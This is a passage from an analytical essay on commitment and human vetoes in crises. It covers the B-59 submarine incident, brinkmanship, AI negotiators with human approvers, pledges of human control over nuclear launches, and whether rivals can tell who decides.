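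The U.S. Navy had orders to find the submarines and bring them to the surface. It signaled to them with practice depth charges the size of hand grenades. Washington had sent a description of the signals to Moscow on October 24, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012). John Peterson, a retired American captain who took part in the hunt, acknowledged that the charges might have sounded very different to the men underwater.

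On October 27 American ships and aircraft forced the submarine B-59 to surface with its batteries exhausted. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly came close to using the nuclear torpedo. Also on board was Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade. The main accounts of what happened differ:

| Source | Setting | What Savitsky did | What stopped him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vadim Orlov, head of the radio intercept unit on B-59 | Underwater, under depth charges | Ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo | He calmed down, and surfaced after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer |
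| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another of the four submarines | On the conning tower, after surfacing | Called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo | A signaling officer blocked the stairway, and Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signaling and called him back |
| Arkhipov, speaking in 1997 | On the conning tower, after surfacing | Was blinded and shocked, and *could* have dived and used his weapons | It became clear that the aircraft was firing past the boat |

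None of the three is an ideal witness. The National Security Archive (2022), which published Arkhipov's talk in English, notes that neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov saw it, but he was angry that the story had come out and considered it an attack on the Soviet navy's reputation. He never mentioned his own part in calming the captain. According to Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given the order Orlov described. But Ketov, one of the four captains, said in a 2012 interview that Savitsky had called for the torpedo. Two more men from B-59 later said much the same, though they did not witness the exchange either. Savitsky probably called for the torpedo, but it is much less certain that he would have fired it.

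Accounts also differ on whose consent was needed. In the popular version, repeated by Peace News, Savitsky needed the agreement of both Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and Arkhipov refused. This would make Arkhipov a clear example of a veto holder. But in his written recollection, reprinted in Secular Solstice's *Vadim Orlov on How Close We Came to Nuclear War*, Orlov describes no vote or refusal. He writes only that the captain "was able to rein in his wrath" and consulted the other two before surfacing.

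Evidence about the rest of the brigade doesn't settle whether a captain needed permission from headquarters to use the nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive reports that the captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the boat. On the submarine B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo tubes, including the one holding the nuclear torpedo, partly to impress his political officer. The officer in charge of the weapon warned that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters, and then reportedly fainted. Shumkov told his subordinates that he had no intention of firing, "because we would go up with it if we did". If the oral instructions governed, a captain could use the torpedo once the Americans had damaged the hull, but if headquarters had to give permission, a captain who could not reach Moscow had no authority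 to use it, whatever the men on board agreed.

In Ketov's account, Arkhipov had an effective veto, whatever the formal rule. He was beside the captain, Savitsky, had noticed that the Americans were signaling, and was senior enough for Savitsky to listen to him. He also had a few seconds to speak because a man and some equipment were stuck in a stairway. It is unclear whether anyone else would have done the same if he had sailed on a different submarine.

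Washington did not know what risk it was running. Burr and Blanton write that nobody on the American side knew the submarines had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy did worry about an incident, and Robert Kennedy thought his brother was most worried during the few minutes on October 24 when McNamara explained the practice depth charges to him. But the president was worrying about a conventional clash. Soviet leaders may not have known how close the captain came either, because the commanders' draft report to Moscow that December did not mention any incident on B-59, and the Soviet side kept the story quiet for more than thirty years.

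The case gives mixed support to Schelling's idea. The danger was real, it came from a subordinate out of contact with his government, and it arose from a confrontation that either side could have ended. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, thinks commanders may have contemplated using nuclear weapons more than once. But the nuclear torpedoes gave Moscow no bargaining advantage, because the Americans did not know about them. If Khrushchev had announced that the submarines carried nuclear weapons and that he could not always reach the captains, he would have been making exactly the kind of threat Schelling described, and the U.S. Navy might well have left the submarines alone.

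It is also unclear whether a nuclear war would have followed. Burr and Blanton think the United States would have answered a nuclear torpedo with its own nuclear weapons, and American carriers had nuclear depth charges aboard. On Pauly and McDermott's account, Kennedy would have had to choose that response, and he had just chosen not to retaliate for the U-2. Restraint would have been far harder after the sinking of an aircraft carrier.

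### How often brinkmanship has worked

States do not seem to have used this kind of threat much. Reiter (2025), in *Brinkmanship*, finds that crises since 1945 have almost never escalated to war inadvertently, and that in the few that did, no state had deliberately created the risk to make a commitment more credible. He argues that leaders in the Berlin, Taiwan Straits and Cuban crises worked to control the danger. This fits his wider thesis that states avoid tying their hands.

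Reiter considers the objection that brinkmanship might work so well that the target gives in before anything goes wrong. He searches two data sets covering all attempts at coercion involving nuclear-armed states for cases where fear of inadvertent war won a concession. He finds none apart from Cuba, which he counts as a partial exception. On his reading, states that move forces forward in a crisis mostly want to be readier to fight.

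The lack of accidental wars is weaker evidence than the lack of successful threats. If each of twenty crises had a 2 percent chance of ending in an accidental war, there would still be about a 67 percent chance that none did. So the record is compatible with crises dangerous enough to frighten a sensible leader. But if such threats regularly worked, the search for concessions should have found more than one partial success. That search depends on judging motives correctly, though, and governments that give way out of fear have good reasons to claim another motive.

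The B-59 incident supports Reiter on motives but raises doubts about control, because it shows that a government trying hard to keep a crisis safe can still miss the most dangerous thing in it. The Americans used practice charges and told Moscow in advance what the signals meant, which a government trying to create a risk of accidental war would be unlikely to do. Yet the message did not reach the captains, and the Navy did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

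Reiter's *Untied Hands* (2025) applies the argument to recent conflicts, including the 2025 fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States, in which he says all sides carefully limited escalation. The much larger American war on Iran since then does not contradict him, since Washington chose it. If rivals expect governments to decide whether to escalate, as happened in both cases, they will usually assume that somebody on the other side can and will stop an accident from becoming a war, so a deliberately risky maneuver will not frighten them much.

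### Risk that neither side can measure

Schelling's die is useful for making threats because both players know the odds and either can stop the rolling. Military AI may introduce chance without known odds or a way for either side to stop the process. Pauly and McDermott cite Peter Katzenstein and Lucia Seybert, who argue that Schelling confused risk, which can be assigned a probability, with uncertainty, which nobody can measure. Weiner makes a similar criticism of deterrence in general, arguing that if luck plays a large part, governments are leaving some things to chance without knowing in advance what they are.

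An army can test an autonomous weapon thousands of times and count how often it fires when it should not. This gives a probability of error in situations like those tested. A crisis between two armed states may be quite different, especially if the other side is jamming the sensors or using autonomous weapons of its own. So tests can measure some of the danger, but probably not the part that matters most in a standoff.

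If both sides underestimate the danger, they will stay in a confrontation too long. Suppose two governments think that a standoff between their autonomous ships has a one-in-sixty chance of starting a war each day. They might accept five days of it for what looks like an 8 percent risk. If the true daily chance is one in six, the risk over those five days is nearly 60 percent. If the rival overestimates the danger instead, it leaves early, and the owner of the ships gains from a fear that has little basis. Uncertainty can therefore produce leverage, but the government that benefits does not know how much danger it has created.

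Payne imagines a system that can escalate a confrontation and that nobody can interrupt once its owner has turned it on. Nobody can see how it reaches its decisions, and he expects this opacity to make an enemy hesitate, which he calls a force for stability. But if the enemy turns on a system too, it isn't clear when either machine would back down, because machines do not feel fear as people do. McDermott (2026), writing about the psychology of nuclear leaders, warns that AI and hypersonic weapons increase time pressure and the risk of misperception. With less time, a person watching the system will catch fewer of its mistakes.

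A government might still use automation to raise the risk in a controlled way. It could switch some of its weapons from needing an operator's approval to firing unless an operator intervenes, then switch them back when the rival withdrew. This requires a person who can reverse the setting, and the reversal has to reach every weapon in time. If nobody can interrupt the machine, the danger continues after the rival has given way, unless the machine itself detects the concession. Brinkmanship with AI therefore requires both imperfect control over accidents and someone who can reliably call off the confrontation.

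## Promises of restraint and refusals to concede

A rival that pulls its ships back from a standoff relies on the other side's promise to end the danger too. A person with a veto can affect the credibility of that promise as much as that of a threat. Because a veto can only block action, it makes a commitment easier to believe when the state would keep it by doing nothing, and harder to believe when keeping it requires action.

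| What the person can stop | Commitment that becomes harder to believe | Commitment that becomes easier to believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attack | The threat to attack | The promise not to attack |
| A concession | The promise to concede | The refusal to concede |
| The end of a punishment | The promise to stop if the rival complies | The threat to keep going |
| The next round of a punishment | The threat to keep going | The promise to stop if the rival complies |

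The last two rows could describe the same bombing campaign under different orders. If the air force has orders to bomb until further notice and a general must approve any halt, the general has a veto over stopping. If the general must approve each morning's raids, the general has a veto over continuing, and the bombing stops when nobody can reach the general.

The table shows only the direction of each effect, on the assumption that the person would sometimes use the veto. For example, if a president wants a war and holds the only veto over it, the veto reassures nobody.

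### The promise inside a threat

Every coercive threat depends on an assurance that compliance will prevent the harm. A family won't pay a kidnapper if they expect the hostage to be killed anyway. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling adds that the victim may need to be told what the coercer does not want.

Steps that make a threat more believable tend to weaken the assurance that the target will be spared if it complies. Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). Suppose a government moves bombers within range of a rival, tells its voters that the rival's leader is a criminal and recruits allies for a war. The rival now has good reason to expect an attack but less reason to think that giving in would prevent it, so it may refuse a demand that it could have accepted. If Pauly is right, some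 threats fail even though the target fully believes them, and a more frightening threat would not help.

A veto over attacking makes promises of restraint more credible and threats less credible. By Myerson's measure, it helps overall only if the veto holder can tell whether the other side has complied.

A machine that always attacked defiant rivals and never attacked compliant ones would escape the dilemma. But it would need to recognize compliance, which is often a matter of degree. A rival might dismantle nine launchers out of ten, or withdraw its soldiers and leave "volunteers" behind. If the rival expects the machine to treat such steps as defiance, it has less reason to begin complying, whereas a person could at least hear its explanation.

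### A punishment that nobody can stop

Suppose a state demands that its neighbor dismantle a missile site by Friday, which would be a loss of 20 for the neighbor. If the neighbor refuses, autonomous drones will bomb its ports for ten days, causing a loss of 5 each day. Nobody can recall the drones once they have taken off.

Before the deadline, the neighbor dismantles the site because it would rather lose 20 than 50. The missing recall button strengthens the threat, as the burned bridge did, because the neighbor can't hope that somebody will lose their nerve halfway through. Once the drones are in the air on Saturday, the neighbor will lose 50 whatever it does and would lose another 20 by dismantling the site, so it keeps its missiles.

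If somebody can recall the drones, the neighbor may have a reason to comply after the bombing starts. Complying is worthwhile when the neighbor's estimate of the chance of a recall, multiplied by the damage still to come, is more than 20.

| Days of bombing completed | Damage still to come | Chance of recall at which complying breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 40% |
| 2 | 40 | 50% |
| 5 | 25 | 80% |

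After six days, the neighbor would save no more from a recall than the site is worth to it, even if the recall were certain. A punishment of fixed length therefore coerces less as it goes on. Schelling argues more generally that victims change their behavior because they expect *more* violence. In the same chapter he notes that the ability to kill a hundred million people would not help the United States stop a Soviet attack, especially if the United States planned to kill them afterwards anyway.

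To get an early surrender, some rulers have threatened to lose control of their troops. Schelling quotes Hitler's warning to the Austrian chancellor Kurt Schuschnigg that once the troops had moved in, nobody could hold back the vengeance, "not even myself". Shakespeare's Henry V tells the town of Harfleur to give up while his soldiers still obey him. Both men offered restraint for a limited time, which could work only if the listener believed that the speaker controlled his men now but would not later. A government with drones it really cannot recall could make the same offer more convincingly, although it would have nothing left to offer after the deadline.

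The state could do the opposite and require a commander to approve each day of bombing after the first. Compliance would then very probably end the punishment, since the commander would only have to do nothing. But the commander might stop before the neighbor gave in. Suppose the bombing has no fixed end and the commander approves another day 80 percent of the time while the neighbor holds out. The bombing would last five days on average and cost the neighbor 25, so the threat would still work. If the commander approves only 70 percent of the time, the bombing would last 3.3 days on average and cost about 17, and the neighbor would do better to hold out.

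### Negotiators with limited authority

A refusal to concede is usually easier to keep than a threat, since the negotiator only has to go on saying no. The difficulty is convincing the other side that the refusal is final. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a man who would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house but bets a third party 5,000 that he will not pay more than 16,000. Once the seller has seen the contract for the bet, the buyer can truthfully say that any price between 16,000 and 20,000 would cost him more than the house is worth to him, because he would also lose the 5,000.

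Governments can get a similar effect by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change. In Schelling's example, if an American trade delegation is free to make the best arrangement it can, its partners may hold out because they expect it to concede before it would let the talks collapse. If a statute limits what the delegation may offer, and Congress plainly won't meet in time to amend it, the partners have to bargain within the limit. The instructions help only if the other side can see them. An agent may also have interests of its own that make its threats more believable. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more believably than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in future cases.

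In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam describes international negotiation as a game played at two levels. At the first, negotiators for each government try to reach a tentative agreement. At the second, each negotiator needs approval at home, such as from a legislature, a cabinet or a party. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win this approval a government's win-set. A deal has to lie inside both win-sets, and neither side can amend it at home without reopening the international talks.

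A small win-set lets a negotiator demand better terms, because the other side knows that anything worse would fail at home. It also reduces the chance that any deal could win approval on both sides. Putnam thought the American separation of powers, under which a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, gave American negotiators more bargaining power and left less room for cooperation.

### An AI negotiator and a human approver

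An AI system that negotiates for a government, with a person who must approve every deal, closely fits Putnam's scheme. The software negotiates at the first level, and the second level may be a single minister, who can veto concessions.

Suppose a navy has impounded a tanker. The country that owns the ship would pay up to 100 million dollars to get it back, and the captor would accept anything above 40 million. If they settle halfway between those limits, the price is 70 million. Now the owner sends an AI negotiator, and the captor knows that the owner's minister will reject any price above 60 million. The range of possible prices shrinks to between 40 and 60 million, the two sides settle at 50 million, and the veto saves the owner 20 million. If the minister's limit were 35 million, there would be no deal, and the owner would lose the 30 million it would have gained by settling at 70 million.

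The owner has to choose the limit before it knows the captor's minimum price. Suppose that minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 80 million, and that any agreed price is halfway between the minimum and the limit. In the table, a failed negotiation counts as a gain of zero.

| Highest price the minister approves | Negotiations that end in a deal | Average price of a deal | Owner's average gain | Captor's average gain |
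| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100% | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 100% | 65 | 35 | 15 |
| 60 | 67% | 50 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 33% | 35 | 21.7 | 1.7 |

The best limit for the owner is about 73 million, at which one negotiation in nine fails. A stricter minister loses deals that would have benefited the owner. At a limit of 60 million, a third of negotiations fail, although the owner would have gained at least 20 million from each of them by paying what the captor needed. The average price of completed deals falls from 65 to 50 million, so a minister who looked only at signed agreements would think the strictness was working.

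Failed talks may also cost much more than a lost ship. If the two countries resumed fighting whenever talks collapsed, and this cost the owner 50 million each time, a limit of 60 million would leave it with an average gain of 16.7 million, less than it would gain with no limit. And if both governments have strict approvers, the owner's may refuse to pay more than 60 million while the captor's refuses to accept less than 65 million. No deal is then possible, even though, without these limits, the most the owner would pay is 60 million above the least the captor would accept.

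This all assumes that the captor believes the limit, and it may have no reason to. If the captor holds out for 70 million and the AI passes this on as a final offer, the minister can either approve a deal worth 30 million to the owner or refuse it and get nothing. The defender faces the same problem in the retaliation game. The captor can predict that the minister will sign, so the announced limit of 60 million has no effect.

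A veto strengthens a refusal to concede only if its holder would refuse. This is why, in Slantchev's example, a hawkish Congress is more useful to a president than a cooperative one, and why Schelling preferred an agent with interests of its own. Suitable veto holders would include a legislative committee that gains votes by looking tough, or a minister who will face many more captors and needs to avoid a reputation for paying ransom.

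Using software as the agent makes the refusal slightly more credible, because the captor can't tire it out or embarrass it. Threatening it would also be pointless. Schelling remarks that a driver who threatens to damage another car will have no effect on an unmanned vehicle, because the threat works only on someone who values the car or their own limbs. The captor therefore has to put any pressure on the people who approve the system's deals. But the owner can probably rewrite the software's instructions in minutes, whereas Schelling's trade delegation would have had to wait for Congress, so the captor has little reason to believe a limit that exists only in the software.

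### Promises that somebody can still refuse

The same veto that makes a refusal more credible also makes every offer provisional. Suppose the captor has to spend 9 million dollars making the tanker seaworthy before handing it over, and has to do so before the minister decides. If the minister is certain to approve, the captor will agree to any price above 49 million. If the captor thinks approval has probability p, it needs a price above 40 + 9/p. With a 70 percent chance of approval, that is nearly 53 million, so the owner pays about 4 million more than if approval were certain. At 45 percent the captor needs 60 million, which is the most the minister would approve. Below 45 percent, no price is acceptable to both the captor and the minister.

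Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot deliver because its own side refuses to ratify the agreement. For example, the U.S. Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which Woodrow Wilson had helped to write. Both kinds of defection may harm the other side equally, and a government can disguise a voluntary defection as an involuntary one by asking its approver to refuse.

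An approver who can amend a deal causes more trouble than one who can only accept or reject it, because the other side will hold back its best offer for the second round of bargaining it expects. In 1974 the U.S. Congress dealt with this problem in trade talks by agreeing in advance to vote on certain agreements within a set time and without amendments, a procedure known as fast track. A human approver for an AI negotiator could accept the same limits. The approver could still reject a bad deal, including one that the other side had tricked the software into accepting, but could no longer use the software's promises as a starting point for further demands.

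In a ceasefire, the party that moves first is exposed in the same way as the captor repairing the ship. If one army has to leave a ridge before the other government's approver has ruled on the deal, its commanders will probably stay where they are. The usual answer is to split the exchange into small steps, so that a refusal at any point does little harm. Software can easily negotiate a hundred small steps, but the human approver then has to make a hundred decisions.

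### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

The best-known promises about human vetoes concern nuclear weapons. In the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), the head of the Arms Control Association, collects their exact wording, which varies a good deal.

| Pledge | Who made it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working paper, 2022 | France, the United Kingdom, the United States | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
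| Biden–Xi meeting, November 16, 2024 | China, the United States | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Act of Congress, 2024 | The United States | AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision takes "positive human actions" |
| National report, May 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
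| National report, 2026 | The United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases, both in advising the president and in carrying out orders to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use |

The 2022 paper's commitment is much broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi. It covers the steps that inform a decision, so a fully automated warning system that alerted a president to an attack would violate it. The same system would be compatible with the 2024 agreement as long as the president gave the order. Russia's sentence is the loosest, since even Perimeter would satisfy it if the officers in the bunker do make the final decision.

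The words "or terminate" in the American report are unusual because the other pledges deal with starting a nuclear war. They are mildly reassuring to an enemy that might want to surrender or accept a ceasefire, since the president's order to stop will pass through people who can understand it. But they also mean that a person must act to stop the war. If an exchange of strikes had already cut the president off from the forces, a rival would be more reassured by a rule that each further launch needed a new order, because the war would then end if no order came.

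Kimball lists no pledges from India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. North Korea's 2022 law instead provides for an automatic launch if an enemy endangers the command system. The wording of a pledge is also easy to withdraw. The U.S. State Department's first draft of a declaration on military AI, in 2023, repeated the sentence from the 2022 paper almost word for word, but the current version omits it.

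### The vote at the United Nations

*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 of December 1, 2025, "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not binding, and states report on their measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

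The United Nations resolution received 118 votes in favor and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which implies that China abstained.

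France and the United Kingdom therefore voted against a text that quotes their own pledge with approval. One possible reason is that the resolution covers whole command and communication systems, including much software that no general would want to supervise in detail, while the existing pledges concern decisions and the actions critical to them. Governments may also dislike having the Assembly tell them how to run their nuclear forces. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American objection to the "unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", but the delegation was explaining its vote on a separate resolution about military AI in general. The votes do show that these governments want to word the promise themselves, but they are poor evidence that any of them means to automate a launch.

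### What a rival learns from a pledge

A pledge of human control is a promise that a machine will not start a nuclear war by itself, not a promise about what the humans will do. Suppose a rival puts the yearly chance of an undeserved nuclear strike at 0.5 percent, with 0.4 points from a deliberate decision by the other side's leaders and 0.1 from a machine acting on an error. If the rival fully believes the pledge and expects a person to catch nine errors in ten, its estimate falls only to 0.41 percent, because the pledge does not reduce the risk of a deliberate strike.

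The same pledge is worth more if the rival expects automation to spread. If the rival thinks an unsupervised launch system would make errors at a rate of 1 percent a year, the total is 1.4 percent without the pledge and 0.5 percent with it. Promising now not to build such a system may therefore do more good than it seems, because it prevents a fear the rival doesn't have yet.

A state that pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launches gives up automatic retaliation, which would have committed it to striking back. The loss is small for a country whose submarines can retaliate days later, but larger for one whose leaders expect to die in the first hour, which may be part of why North Korea has not made the pledge. In a crisis, the pledge may also protect the state that makes it, because a rival that doesn't fear a sudden launch by a machine has less reason to strike first.

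It is harder to say whether a rival should believe the pledge. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) examines a more ambitious promise, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. It identifies two problems that also apply to human-control pledges. The first is that power shifts, so a state that gives up little by keeping its promise today may later be able to gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. The penalty for breaking the promise has to be larger than that advantage. The second is that governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the nuclear agreement then under negotiation. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

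They also doubt that audience costs would make such promises much more credible, since voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seems to benefit. A government that automated part of its nuclear forces during a war would probably say the enemy had left it no choice, and many voters would agree.

Power is less of a problem for human-control pledges than for the promise that Patell and Guest have in mind. Handing a launch decision to a machine gives a government no decisive advantage over its enemies, and leaders who broke the pledge would lose authority themselves, so they have a selfish reason to keep it. Changes of government matter more, because most of the pledges are statements by particular leaders or officials. The American act of Congress is an exception, since a new president can't repeal it alone.

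### The proposals of 2026

Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting an algorithm decide to launch but have made no formal commitments to rule it out. Several proposals this year aim to establish such commitments.

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to commit, by coordinated action or in a binding agreement, to keeping humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers in the command system that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. For example, software that helps to detect attacks would have no physical connection to launch authority, and no AI would choose targets. Leaving out that connection resembles what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action after which breaking the promise would be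 difficult or impossible. But it is much weaker, because engineers could install the connection, although that takes longer than changing a policy.

In July a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear operations (Clarke 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). A government could accept such a treaty while insisting that its own integration was careful. The declaration, reproduced in The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold*, is more specific about time, asking states to extend decision time and move away from launch-on-warning. A president with six minutes to decide, a checklist and a room full of officers expecting approval would satisfy every pledge in the table above, but would do little to reassure a rival about false alarms.

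The most recent appeal came on December 4, when the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The parties have renounced nuclear weapons, so they had no launch decisions to make promises about.

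## Whether a rival can tell who decides

If all nine nuclear-armed states promised to keep people in control of their launches, none could easily check whether the others kept the promise. A state's claim to have handed its launches over to a machine would be about as hard to check. Either statement changes a rival's behavior only if the rival believes it. In most of the worked examples so far, each side knew what kind of system the other had, which made commitment look easier than it is.

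### When the first move is hard to see

An advancing army can see that a bridge has burned. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) considered a second player who gets an occasionally wrong report of the first player's move, and found that even a slight amount of error eliminates the advantage of committing first.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, discuss this result using an example in which two firms choose how much to produce. The firms' payoffs also fit a state that decides whether to automate its retaliation and a rival that then decides whether to press a dispute. The state's payoff comes first in each cell.

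| | Rival presses | Rival holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State keeps a person in control | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| State automates | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the state is better off with a person in control, because an automatic system might go off by accident. But the rival does better by pressing against a person and holding back against a machine. If the rival can see perfectly which one the state has chosen, the state gets a payoff of 6 with a person in control and 7 with a machine, so it automates.

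Now suppose the rival relies on spies who are right 99 times in 100. If the rival is certain that the state has automated, it will treat a report of human control as one of the spies' mistakes and hold back anyway. The state could then secretly keep a person in control and get 10, so the rival's certainty is unjustified. If the rival is instead certain that a person is in control, it ignores any report of automation and presses, and the state gains nothing by automating. Only this second pattern is stable, so the state gets 6, the same as if it could not commit.

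This argument assumes that each side settles on a single course of action. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens 1997) objects that players may also randomize, and shows that the game always has an equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the error is small. With the payoffs above and reports that are wrong 1 percent of the time, the state automates 99.5 percent of the time and gets an average payoff of 6.98, almost the full 7. With 10 percent error it still averages 6.73. The equilibrium disappears once more than one report in seven is wrong, because the state then does better by keeping a person in control and hoping for a mistaken report.

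Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object more simply that only a rival with no doubt about the state's choice would ignore evidence about it, and real rivals are rarely so sure. Suppose the rival at first thinks automation and human control equally likely, and its reports are right nine times in ten. It will act on them, and the state then averages 6.7 by automating and 6.4 by keeping a person. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, the advantage also disappears if checking lowers the rival's payoff even slightly, since a fully rational rival that already knows the answer won't check. The advantage returns if the players are less than fully rational.

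Experiments also favor the critics. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had economics students play a similar game at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each first mover sealed a written choice in an envelope. The second mover saw only a signal on the outside, which was wrong 1 percent of the time in one group and 10 percent in another. In the first round, 13 of the 20 first movers in the 1 percent group made the committing move, compared with 7 of 20 in the 10 percent group. By the fifth round, 19 and 14 did.

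The students who moved second could learn how far to trust the signals because they opened the envelopes after every round. Governments lack that advantage. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, notes that models of guards and attackers similarly tend to assume the attacker can watch the guards many times before acting. A rival can photograph missile silos every day without ever seeing who would decide on a launch. The errors in the experiment were also random, whereas a government can choose much of what its rival sees.

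### Instructions that outsiders cannot read

Software follows instructions, much like an agent working under a contract. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract outsiders can't see does not commit the employer who wrote it, in the basic case where an ordinary contract would already make the agent do what the employer wants. The employer could replace tough instructions with more convenient ones without the other side noticing, so the other side has no reason to expect toughness.

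The answer changes if the contract contains provisions the employer needed anyway, since these can commit the agent as a side effect. Autonomous drones may be an example. An army whose radio links are under attack has a good military reason to let its drones continue without a link. A rival who knows this can believe that nobody will be able to call the drones back, because the army would have programmed them that way even if no rival were watching.

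Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, point out that outsiders can often see that someone has hired an agent, even if they can't see the terms. In their example, one player offers the other either $1 or $5 out of $6. The second player would accept $1, since refusing leaves both with nothing. But the second player could hire an agent who is paid only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. The first player sees the agent and should wonder why anyone would hire one just to accept $1. If the first player thinks the chance that the contract rewards refusing the low offer is above four in five, it makes the high offer.

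By the same reasoning, an expensive automated launch system suggests that its owner wants it to fire when people would not. The inference is weaker here, because governments also automate for other reasons, such as speed. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that nobody can change the contract once the game begins, but an operator may be able to change software during a crisis.

### Bluffing in both directions

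The state gets its best outcome in the table, 10, if the rival holds back because it believes in a machine that doesn't exist. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) see the same temptation in nuclear automation in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. A state that falsely claims to have automated its launches may gain the leverage without the danger. Rivals know this, and they also know that leaders hate giving up control, so they will doubt true claims as well. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more believable from a government that is losing on the battlefield, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army.

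They also argue that the claim can work even if the rival doesn't fully believe it. In the retaliation game, the challenger holds back if it sees more than a 9 percent chance of retaliation. If it thinks a person would never retaliate and a machine always would, a 10 percent chance that the machine exists is enough to deter it. A rival that would gain half as much as retaliation would cost it is harder to bluff. If it expects a person to retaliate one time in five, it holds back only when it thinks the machine is more than 37.5 percent likely to exist. Both figures assume that the machine never fires by mistake.

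Schwartz and Horowitz tested automated threats on British politicians and citizens, but told them that the system existed. Their results therefore measure the effect of a claim that people already accept, not how many people would believe a government that made it.

A state can also lie by claiming that a person is in control when a machine is, perhaps to reassure its rivals or avoid condemnation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that governments announce in advance that they will penalize anyone they discover building an automated launch system, for example with economic sanctions. This might discourage some states. But a state that automates because it fears an attack on its leaders would have one more reason to hide the system, and a hidden system deters nobody but could still start a war by accident.

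A true claim of human control may also become false. A software update may be enough to change a weapon from one that needs an operator's approval to one that fires unless the operator objects, and the launcher would look the same in satellite images.

Doubt about who decides affects threats and promises differently. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that autonomy may make threats more credible if a state can signal it effectively, but that uncertainty alone about whether anyone can revoke a machine's decision may undermine reassurance. A rival that sees a 10 percent chance that launch decisions are automated might therefore be deterred from attacking, but also doubt that backing down will keep it safe. A government that stays vague about its launch system gains some deterrence but gives its rival more reason to fear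 an unprovoked strike.

In the table, both sides do worst when the state has automated and the rival presses anyway. This can happen because the state kept the automation secret, as the Soviet government did in *Dr. Strangelove*, or because the rival mistakes a true announcement for a bluff.

### Why Perimeter stayed secret

Valery Yarynich, who helped to perfect Perimeter, saw it as a way to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves, but he opposed hiding it from the Americans. The journalist David Hoffman recalled in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity", since a retaliatory system deters an adversary only if the adversary knows about it.

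In a radio interview with Raz (2009), Nicholas Thompson gave two further reasons for the secrecy. Soviet officials were so secretive that they didn't tell their own arms negotiators. And if the Americans knew about the system, they would have a better chance of disabling, tricking or destroying it.

Perimeter could restrain Soviet leaders without being announced, but that doesn't explain why Moscow kept it secret. Soviet leaders could have waited out a doubtful warning just as calmly if Washington had known about the system, and they would have gained some deterrence. A habit of secrecy probably explains part of the silence, although Khrushchev had boasted about automatic rockets.

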